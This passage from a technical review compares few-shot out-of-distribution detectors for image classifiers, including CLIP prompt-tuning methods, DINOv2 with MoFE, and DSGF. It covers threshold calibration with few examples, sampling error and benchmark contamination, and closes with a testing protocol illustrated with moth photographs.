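Three of the four results got worse, two of them by only about half a point. Their average improved slightly, but average AUROC fell from 92.7% to 92.2%. OOD detection worsened more clearly with maximum softmax probability, where average FPR@95 rose from 40.9% to 48.1%. Fine-tuning still clearly helped classification, raising ID accuracy from 81.7% to 86.0%.

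Their own method, Mixture of Feature Experts (MoFE), limits how much the classes interfere with one another. It divides the classes into groups, using a dictionary of word meanings and the similarity of the classes' features, then replaces the last transformer layer with a copy for each group. A small router uses an image's features to choose which copy, or "expert", processes it. Each expert learns to tell its own classes apart and to recognise everything else as "other", which is a simpler problem than handling all 1,000 classes in one layer.

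MoFE lowered average FPR@95 from 29.3% to 22.6%. Zhao and colleagues then added a form of Mixup, which trains on blends of two images. Their version blends images less strongly for classes the model already recognises well, and penalises growth in the length of the feature vectors. Without that penalty, Mixup alone made detection slightly worse than leaving the model frozen. With MoFE and the full version of Mixup, FPR@95 fell to 17.0% and ID accuracy rose to 86.4%.

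This is much better than DSGF's result on the same four OOD collections, but it took more than a million labelled images. The gains levelled off at seven experts. If 200 moth photographs were divided among seven experts, each would have about 29 pictures of the species assigned to it. Zhao and colleagues tested MoFE mainly on plants, scenes and textures, so its effect on closely related new classes is unclear.

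### Averaging the weights

Another possibility is to fine-tune normally and then average the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta_{ft}.$$

The result is one ordinary network, with no extra cost when it runs. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the original model and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. None of the detectors in this section uses weight averaging, but the mathematics gives some idea of how it would compare with concatenation. If fine-tuning has moved the weights only slightly, the features of the averaged network are close to an average of the two models' features:

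$$h_\alpha(x)\approx(1-\alpha)\,h_o(x)+\alpha\,h_{ft}(x).$$

Averaging the two models' features could restore some of what fine-tuning removed, but it hides differences between them. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in both models for a familiar moth, but 2 in one model and 0 in the other for an unknown moth. The average is 1 for both moths, while concatenation keeps the separate values that distinguish them.

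The approximation is more likely to hold after light fine-tuning. If the weights have moved far, the averaged network can behave differently from both the original and the fine-tuned model. The method also needs a value for $\alpha$, which is hard to choose without OOD examples. It suits full fine-tuning better than prompt tuning, because the original model has no prompt tokens to average with the trained ones.

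### Learning only a prompt

Most recent few-shot detectors build on CLIP and freeze both its image and text encoders. CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few trainable vectors, which the text encoder combines with each class name to produce a class vector. Because the image encoder is frozen, training can't damage the image features.

LoCoOp adds a way to get OOD examples from ID photographs. It compares each of an image's 196 patches with all the class vectors. If the correct class is not among a patch's 200 best matches, LoCoOp treats the patch as background and trains the model to give every class equal probability for that patch. In a moth photograph, patches of the white sheet would serve as examples of "not a moth". This should help the model recognise a photograph of a car park as OOD, but help less with a new species on the same sheet.

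The usual score for these detectors, MCM, is the maximum softmax probability over the similarities between the image and the class vectors. GL-MCM adds the highest probability for any single patch, so an object from a known class can still get a high score when it fills only part of the image.

Dong and colleagues compared LoCoOp with DSGF at 16 shots on ImageNet-1k. DSGF used prompt tokens and the energy score, and LoCoOp used GL-MCM:

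| Measure | LoCoOp | DSGF |
|---|---|---|
| FPR@95, iNaturalist plants | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| FPR@95, SUN | 23.4% | 42.3% |
| FPR@95, Places | 32.9% | 50.3% |
| FPR@95, textures | 42.3% | 48.2% |
| Average FPR@95 | 28.66% | 36.07% |
| Average AUROC | 93.53% | 91.34% |
| ID accuracy | 71.70% | 76.69% |

LoCoOp is better on average because of the two scene collections, while DSGF is far better on plants. Pre-training could explain much of this difference. CLIP learned from about 29 times as many images as ImageNet-21k contains, but ImageNet-21k has human-made labels, including many for plants and all the ID classes in this test. These labels probably help DSGF with both plants and ID accuracy.

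LoCoOp is only 0.4 points less accurate than CoOp, although Dong and colleagues criticise it for sacrificing accuracy to improve detection. Most of its five-point gap to DSGF was already present in CoOp, which lacks LoCoOp's background loss.

*Enhancing Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection via the Refinement of Foreground and Background* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average FPR@95 of 35.5% and an AUROC of 90.8% for CLIP with GL-MCM and no task training. This setup needs the class names but no labelled images, and it detects out-of-distribution inputs about as well as DSGF does with 16,000 labelled images. A comparison between DSGF and any CLIP-based detector therefore reflects the pre-trained model at least as much as the method.

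### Keeping the prompt close to CLIP

Even with a frozen image encoder, learning from a few examples can make detection worse. LoCoOp does better than CLIP with no further training in the usual tests, but worse in harder ones. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduces GOOD to prevent this. During training, GOOD penalises differences between the outputs of the learned prompt, $f$, and those of CLIP with an ordinary prompt, $g$. GOOD needs only one model after training.

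For each training image, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-u)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LoCoOp}}+\eta\,u\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\lvert f_c-g_c\rvert,$$

where $u$ is CLIP's confidence in its top class and $\eta$ is 0.3. If CLIP is 90% confident, the ordinary loss has a weight of 0.1 and the penalty a weight of 0.27. At 20% confidence, the weights are 0.8 and 0.06. The prompt therefore stays close to CLIP where CLIP is confident and learns more freely where it isn't. This assumes that CLIP's confidence is reliable. If CLIP confidently mistakes one moth for another, GOOD reduces the weight of the label that would correct it.

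The method comes with an upper bound on the error of $f$:

$$\text{error}(f)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{train}}(f,\text{truth})}+\mathrm{TV}(f,g)+d+\text{constant}.$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the training data. $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities, and $d$ depends on how different the training and test data look to the general model. A simpler inequality shows why staying close to $g$ can help:

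$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{test}}(f,\text{truth})\le\mathrm{TV}_{\text{test}}(g,\text{truth})+\mathrm{TV}_{\text{test}}(f,g).$$

If CLIP makes few errors and $f$ stays close to it, $f$ can't make many more. This argument supports using the penalty but doesn't guarantee good detection. $f$ has to stay close to CLIP on the test inputs, including OOD inputs, but the penalty applies only to training images. In the proof of the full bound, $\mathrm{TV}(f,g)$ likewise includes a part measured on test data. The bound also counts an OOD prediction as correct only if it is spread evenly over all the classes, which is not the same as a good AUROC or FPR@95.

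On the harder tests, GOOD removed most of the damage. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets with similar but separate classes, and OpenImage-O is a varied collection of other objects. The figures are FPR@95 with the MCM score:

| ID data / OOD data | CLIP, untrained | LoCoOp | GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 / ImageNet-20 | 5.6% | 28.2% | 5.7% |
| ImageNet-20 / ImageNet-10 | 11.9% | 34.4% | 16.1% |
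| ImageNet-1k / SSB-hard | 88.8% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-1k / NINCO | 79.2% | 82.5% | 79.2% |
| ImageNet-1k / OpenImage-O | 41.4% | 45.1% | 41.4% |

GOOD beats CLIP without fine-tuning by a tiny margin at most, so the labelled images did little to improve detection on these tests. CLIP is also poor at detecting new classes that resemble the known ones, as the results on SSB-hard and NINCO show.

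On the four usual OOD collections, GOOD lowered LoCoOp's FPR@95 with GL-MCM from 34.6% to 31.2% at one shot and from 29.4% to 28.8% at 16 shots. The paper also reports a one-shot AUROC gain from 91.06% to 92.02%, but the first figure is an arithmetic error. LoCoOp's four results average 92.06%, so AUROC did not improve. GOOD's ID accuracy was about one point lower than LoCoOp's at both shot counts.

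GOOD's performance also depends on the choice of general model. In the one-shot setting with GL-MCM, replacing CLIP's ordinary prompt with one trained on ImageNet-21k reduced GOOD's FPR@95 from 32.1% to 28.9%.

### Few-shot results from 2025 and 2026

A more recent method keeps the original prompt in use alongside the learned one. Lu, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *FA*, start with two identical prompts, freeze one and train the other. For an image of class $c$, the loss is

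$$-\log\frac{e^{s_c^f/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j^f/\tau}+K\sum_j e^{s_j^o/\tau}},$$

where $s_j^f$ and $s_j^o$ are the image's similarities to class $j$ under the trained and frozen prompts, $\tau$ is a scaling constant and $K$ is 3. At the start, the two prompts give the same similarities, so the correct class can't have a probability above 25%. The trained prompt has to match ID images better than the original does before the loss can become small.

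FA uses both prompts to score a new image, so it resembles the two-model detectors but takes less compute. It stores two vectors per class instead of one, but the image passes through only one network.

Li and colleagues' method, FoBoR, is an addition to existing detectors. It penalises background patches more strongly if CLIP's attention links them closely to the whole image. It also identifies parts of the object that resemble another class, such as a husky's wolf-like ears, and trains the model to be less certain about them. They ran several detectors under the same protocol with three random seeds. The table gives average FPR@95 on the four usual OOD collections:

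| Detector | 1 shot | 16 shots |
|---|---|---|
| LoCoOp | 35.5% | 30.6% |
| LoCoOp + FoBoR | 33.8% | 28.2% |
| Mambo | 35.1% | 27.1% |
| Mambo + FoBoR | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| FA | 29.9% | 27.3% |
| FA + FoBoR | 28.8% | 26.1% |

With one labelled image per class, LoCoOp is no better than untrained CLIP. FA is more than five points better, and 15 more images per class improve it by less than three. FoBoR's gains over FA are about one point, but the standard deviation across runs is up to 1.7, so they could be due to chance. Its effect on LoCoOp and Mambo is usually larger.

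The best of these detectors is about ten points better than DSGF at 16 shots, but new classes that resemble the known ones are still hard to detect. Mambo with FoBoR had an average FPR@95 of 54.8% on SSB-hard, NINCO and a third set of unfamiliar objects, compared with 29.1% on less similar images. MM-Log, which combines original and adapted CLIP features, had a better FPR@95 of 18.5% on the four usual collections, though it may have used a different number of shots.

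Learning only a prompt is also less promising for specialised images, because better class vectors can't add a distinction that the image features lack. In the plant-disease tests, adding tuned image features to CLIP's original ones greatly improved detection.

### Accuracy and cost

This table gives storage and computation as multiples of those for one Base-size vision transformer with 16-pixel patches. The figures are estimates based on network size and leave out stored training features.

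| Detector | Pre-training images | Images for the task | FPR@95 / AUROC | ID accuracy | Storage | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSGF, prompt tokens | 14 million | 16 per class | 36.1% / 91.3% | 76.7% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Linear probe, energy | 14 million | 16 per class | 34.6% / 91.2% | 72.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| CLIP, untrained, GL-MCM | 400 million | none | 35.5% / 90.8% | 67.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
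| LoCoOp | 400 million | 16 per class | 28.7% / 93.5% | 71.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| GOOD | 400 million | 16 per class | 28.8% / 92.9% | 70.3% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| FA + FoBoR | 400 million | 16 per class | 26.1% / 93.8% | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DINOv2, frozen † | 142 million | full training set | 29.3% / 92.7% | 81.7% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| DINOv2 with MoFE † | 142 million | full training set | 17.0% / 95.9% | 86.4% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
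| DINOv3 Large, frozen ‡ | 1.7 billion | full set, unlabelled | – / 88.7% | – | 3.5 | 3.5 |

† This result is not comparable with the few-shot results because the detector uses the full ImageNet-1k training set.
‡ This result is not comparable with any other row because the ID data are ImageNet-200 and the OOD inputs come from new classes similar to the ID classes.

The linear probe is the only single-model detector in the table that uses the same pre-trained model, shot count and test data as DSGF. It has a slightly lower FPR@95 with half the computation, but DSGF has better ID accuracy. Most of that accuracy comes from the prompt tokens, which reach 76.3% without fusion.

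The CLIP-based results come from different research groups, so small differences between them mean little. For example, LoCoOp's 16-shot FPR@95 is 28.7%, 29.4% or 30.6%, depending on who ran the method.

A single model doesn't always need less computation or memory than two, either. One pass through the large DINOv3 model takes about 75% more computation than DSGF's two passes through a Base-size model. The frozen DINOv2 detector is much smaller, but its nearest-neighbour search needs about 3.9 gigabytes of stored features for the full ImageNet-1k training set, more than ten times the size of the network.

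## How can the threshold be set and the detector tested with few examples?

The threshold should be set using photographs of known species that neither model has trained on. These photographs don't need species labels, but it takes about 200 of them to place the threshold accurately. Someone with two photographs of each of 100 moth species has usually trained on all 200. Published results mostly avoid this problem, because FPR@95 is calculated with a threshold set on the ID test set, which for ImageNet-1k has up to 50,000 images, and AUROC uses no fixed threshold.

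Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue that a detector in use needs one threshold, chosen before anyone knows what OOD inputs will arrive. They recommend tuning it on ID data or on a separate validation set of OOD images, then keeping it the same for every test. The choice between the two matters a great deal. The table shows their results for ODIN, a variant of the maximum softmax probability, on a network trained on CIFAR-10:

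| How the threshold is chosen | ID images flagged | Tiny-ImageNet accepted | Scenes accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of ID images | 5.0% | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| Tune on CIFAR-100 as OOD data | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

CIFAR-100 images look much like CIFAR-10 images, so tuning the threshold on CIFAR-100 makes it strict enough to flag one ID image in five as OOD. Calibrating the threshold on ID images directly controls the number of false alarms, whatever the OOD inputs are.

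### Why training images make poor calibration data

The nearest-neighbour score used by Dong and colleagues compares an image only with its closest match among the training images. A training image's closest match is itself, with a similarity of exactly 1, so a threshold set on the training images' scores would also be 1, and the detector would reject practically every new photograph. The self-match has little effect on the domain filter, which uses the 50th neighbour, because it takes up only one of the 50 places.

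Scores based on class means have a milder version of the same fault. *Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) compares each image with a prototype, the average feature vector of a class scaled to length one. Suppose a species has two training photographs with a cosine similarity of 0.5 between them. Each has a similarity of 0.87 to the prototype, because it makes up half of the average. A new photograph with a similarity of 0.5 to both has a similarity of only 0.58 to the prototype.

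Removing the self-match is not enough for the fine-tuned model, because training has already pulled photographs of the same species together. The original model has not been fitted to this task, so the two sets of scores have different biases. Suppose the similarities to the nearest other photograph are as follows:

| Photographs | Original features, mean and standard deviation | Fine-tuned features, mean and standard deviation |
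|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 0.70 and 0.05 | 0.95 and 0.01 |
| New photographs of known species | 0.70 and 0.05 | 0.80 and 0.05 |

If the user standardises with the training photographs, a typical new moth of a known species scores 0 in the original features and −15 in the fine-tuned ones. A threshold based on the training scores would reject it.

Moving the threshold would not fully solve the problem, because standardising with the training photographs also gives the fine-tuned model far too much weight. A photograph of a car park might have similarities of 0.40 in the original features and 0.78 in the fine-tuned ones. If the two scores vary independently among familiar moths, correct standardisation puts the car park's average score 4.5 standard deviations below a typical familiar moth's. Standardising with the training photographs reduces the gap to 1.6. GNOME avoids this by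 using ID validation data instead.

### Leave-one-out scoring

Leave-one-out scoring removes each training photograph from the reference set before measuring its similarity to the rest, so no photograph is compared with itself. This works well for the original features, but it has three limitations when each class has only two training photographs.

First, each left-out photograph has only one other picture of its species to match, while a new moth will have two. Suppose each picture has an 80% chance of being a close enough match, independently of the other. Then 80% of the left-out photographs pass, compared with 96% of new ones, so the user would set the threshold lower than necessary and accept more unknown species. With only one picture per species, leave-one-out scoring is useless because there is no other picture to match.

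The 200 scores are also not independent. If two photographs of a species are each other's nearest neighbours, they have the same score because similarity is symmetric. The 200 photographs may then give only about 100 different values.

Finally, the fine-tuned model was still trained on the left-out photograph. To fix this, the user could fine-tune ten more copies, each without a different 20 of the 200 photographs, and score those 20 with the copy that was not trained on them. Any classification layer on the joined features would also have to be retrained without those 20. This is practical with 200 images, but each copy has slightly less training data than the final model, and scores from different copies may be on slightly different scales.

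### Calibrating with unlabelled photographs

Setting the threshold requires only the scores of familiar moths, so the user can do it without labelled photographs. The user scores unlabelled photographs from the light trap with the finished detector and sets the threshold so that 5% of them score below it. This avoids the problems of leave-one-out scoring, but some of the photographs may show unknown species.

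Suppose 20 of 200 trap photographs show unknown species, and the detector gives all of them lower scores than any familiar moth. A threshold at the tenth-lowest score would then let about half of future unknown moths pass, although a better threshold would catch nearly all of them. To correct this, an expert can check photographs from the lowest score upward, discarding unknown species, until ten familiar moths have turned up, which takes 30 photographs. The tenth familiar moth's score becomes the threshold, which will accept about 94.5% of familiar moths on average.

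The calibration photographs must also resemble future ones. Pictures from one warm night in July are little help in setting a threshold for October, and 50 pictures of the same moth are much less useful than 50 pictures of different moths. The 95% acceptance rate is also an average over whatever the trap catches, so if a rare species makes up 1% of the photographs, the detector could flag every photograph of that species and still accept 95% overall.

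### The sampling error of the threshold

Suppose the user has $n$ independent ID scores and sets the threshold at the $k$-th lowest. The share $A$ of future ID inputs that pass follows a beta distribution, provided that they come from the same source and the scores have no ties:

$$A \sim \text{Beta}(n+1-k,\;k), \qquad \text{mean} = 1-\frac{k}{n+1}.$$

For example, when $k=1$, the threshold is the lowest calibration score. Fewer than a share $a$ of future ID inputs pass only if all $n$ calibration images came from the highest-scoring share $a$ of ID inputs, which has probability $a^n$. With $n=20$, there is a 5% chance that fewer than 86.1% of future ID inputs pass.

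| Calibration images | Threshold | Mean share accepted | Standard deviation | 5% chance of accepting less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | lowest score | 95.2% | 4.5 points | 86.1% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 95.0% | 2.1 points | 91.1% |
| 200 | 10th lowest | 95.0% | 1.5 points | 92.3% |
| 1,000 | 50th lowest | 95.0% | 0.7 points | 93.8% |

Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, credit this result to earlier work and test it on photographs of house numbers. They made 53 calibration sets of 10,000 images each and used each set to choose a threshold meant to flag 10% of ID inputs. The share actually flagged varied between thresholds almost exactly as the formula predicts.

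The effect on unknown species can be much larger. Suppose the scores of familiar and unknown moths are normally distributed with the same spread, and unknown moths average 2.5 standard deviations lower. A threshold that accepts exactly 95% of familiar moths then accepts 20% of unknown ones. Across different samples of 20 calibration images, the middle 90% of thresholds accept between 8% and 62% of unknown moths. With 200 images per sample, the range is 14% to 28%.

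A user who can't tolerate many false alarms may want to be 95% sure of accepting at least 95% of familiar moths. This takes at least 59 calibration images, and with exactly 59 the threshold must be the lowest score. With 200 images, the threshold can be the fifth-lowest score. That threshold accepts 97.5% of familiar moths on average, but in the example above it would also accept about 29% of unknown ones.

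Test results have sampling error too. Novello and colleagues correct AUROC so that, with 99% confidence, it doesn't understate how many ID inputs the detector flags. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and similar OOD inputs, this lowers the nearest-neighbour AUROC from 90.7% to 89.7%. The correction is usually one to two points on the standard image benchmarks they used, and larger on small test sets. It doesn't account for variation from the choice of OOD images or of the few training examples.

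### ID objects in OOD test sets

Some common OOD test sets contain many images that show ID classes. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets used with ImageNet-1k and found ID objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the texture images and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images. Some test categories, such as hayfields, match an ID class directly, since hay is an ImageNet-1k class. In other images, the ID object is incidental, such as a zebra in the texture category "striped".

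Dong and colleagues use these three collections and a fourth, SUN, which was not in the survey. Because Places is contaminated, a perfect detector that accepted 95% of images with ID objects and no others would have an FPR@95 of 56.5% on it with ImageNet-1k as the ID dataset. At 16 shots, DSGF had 50.3% and LoCoOp 32.9%, so both must have rejected many pictures that contain an ID object, and LoCoOp's lower figure is not clear evidence of better detection. The problem is specific to ImageNet-1k, since a hayfield is still a valid OOD input for a classifier of food or pets.

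Contamination can also favour weaker models. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a picture of a flying fox, a type of bat, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are an ID class, and this counted as an error. An older network labelled the picture a squirrel monkey, with low confidence, and this counted as a successful detection. To avoid such cases, the team made NINCO, a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image for ID objects.

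ID datasets can also contain OOD images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) examined 2,597 ImageNet-1k validation images that other researchers could not assign to any of the thousand classes, and confirmed that 655 show something outside those classes. These make up only 1.3% of the validation set, so even if all 655 had the lowest scores, a threshold meant to accept 95% of ID images would accept 96.3% of the correctly labelled ones. With 20 calibration images, however, a single mislabelled image could set the threshold.

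These 655 images also make a very hard test. No combination of classifier and detector had an FPR@95 below 51%. One reason may be that the images come from the same source as the ID images, so a detector can't use differences in style to tell them apart. But people had already mislabelled these images, so they are probably harder to detect than most unknown inputs.

### Classes already seen in pre-training

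Pre-training on ImageNet-21k may have covered some of the OOD classes, but there is little evidence that this makes them easier to detect. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the pre-training helped about equally with OOD classes that overlap with ImageNet-21k and those that don't.

Including a class in pre-training doesn't guarantee that a model will detect it as OOD either. A vision transformer trained to classify all of ImageNet-21k labelled 92% of Galápagos fur seals as fur seals. After fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k, a model with the same pre-training accepted 98% of these seals as in-distribution with the Mahalanobis score, and often confused them with sea lions.

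Yang and colleagues address the same concern with medical images, which they consider unfamiliar to DINOv2. With slides of colon tissue as the ID data, the original features had an FPR@95 of 0.1% on chest X-rays. This suggests that the original features can separate kinds of image that the model wasn't trained on. But X-rays and tissue slides look very different, so the result doesn't show that the features can separate two species of moth that the model wasn't trained on.

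### Tuned settings and lucky draws

Using extra labelled images to choose settings raises the true shot count, and using the test set also inflates the result. If ten settings are equally good and each measured AUROC has a random error of one point, the best of the ten will look about 1.5 points better than it is. That is more than the gain of about one point that fused adapters and prompt tokens show over the linear probe on ImageNet-1k. Dong and colleagues do not say which images they used to choose their settings.

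The choice of training photographs adds more variation, which only repeated draws can measure. Both detectors should use the same draws, because an unlucky pair of photographs will usually hurt both. Suppose AUROC has a standard deviation of three points between draws, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two detectors. After 20 draws, the standard error of the difference is 0.3 points if they share draws and 0.95 if they don't. A one-point advantage would be clear only with shared draws.

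Yang and colleagues repeated their tests with five random seeds and compared the results with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For a single dataset, five pairs are too few for the two-sided test to reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, because the p-value is 0.0625 even if one detector wins all five. With six pairs, winning all six would give a p-value of 0.031.

### A test protocol

1. **Fix the settings first.** Take them from another dataset, or choose them by cross-validation within the few labelled examples. Use the same search for every detector.

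2. **Include strong single-model baselines.** These should be nearest neighbours on the original features, a linear probe, and the tuned model without fusion. Two tuned copies with averaged scores would show whether the original model adds more than any second model would. Report ID accuracy for every detector that classifies.

3. **Test unseen classes and foreign inputs separately.** For unseen classes, hold out a third of the species in each draw and keep them out of the calibration images too. With 100 species and two photographs each, this gives about 66 test images, so an FPR of 30% has a standard error of at least 5.6 points. For foreign inputs, use unrelated photographs and simple synthetic images. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest failing a detector that accepts more than 10% of any synthetic type, such as plain black images. One convolutional network with the Mahalanobis score accepted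 all of the black images.

4. **Use one threshold for everything.** Set it on ID images that are in neither the training set nor the test set. Report the share of familiar images flagged and the share of each OOD class accepted, as well as AUROC, because an average can hide a species that nearly always passes.

5. **Repeat the draw of training images.** Use at least six draws, preferably 20, with the same draws for every detector. Report the spread as well as the mean.

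6. **Count every image used to build the detector.** Gul and colleagues describe their method as training-free, but it still needs labelled ID images for its prototypes. A moth detector might use 200 labelled photographs for training, 500 more to choose its settings and 200 unlabelled ones for the threshold, 30 of which an expert checks. That is 900 photographs and 730 expert judgements, although the usual name for it would be a 2-shot detector.
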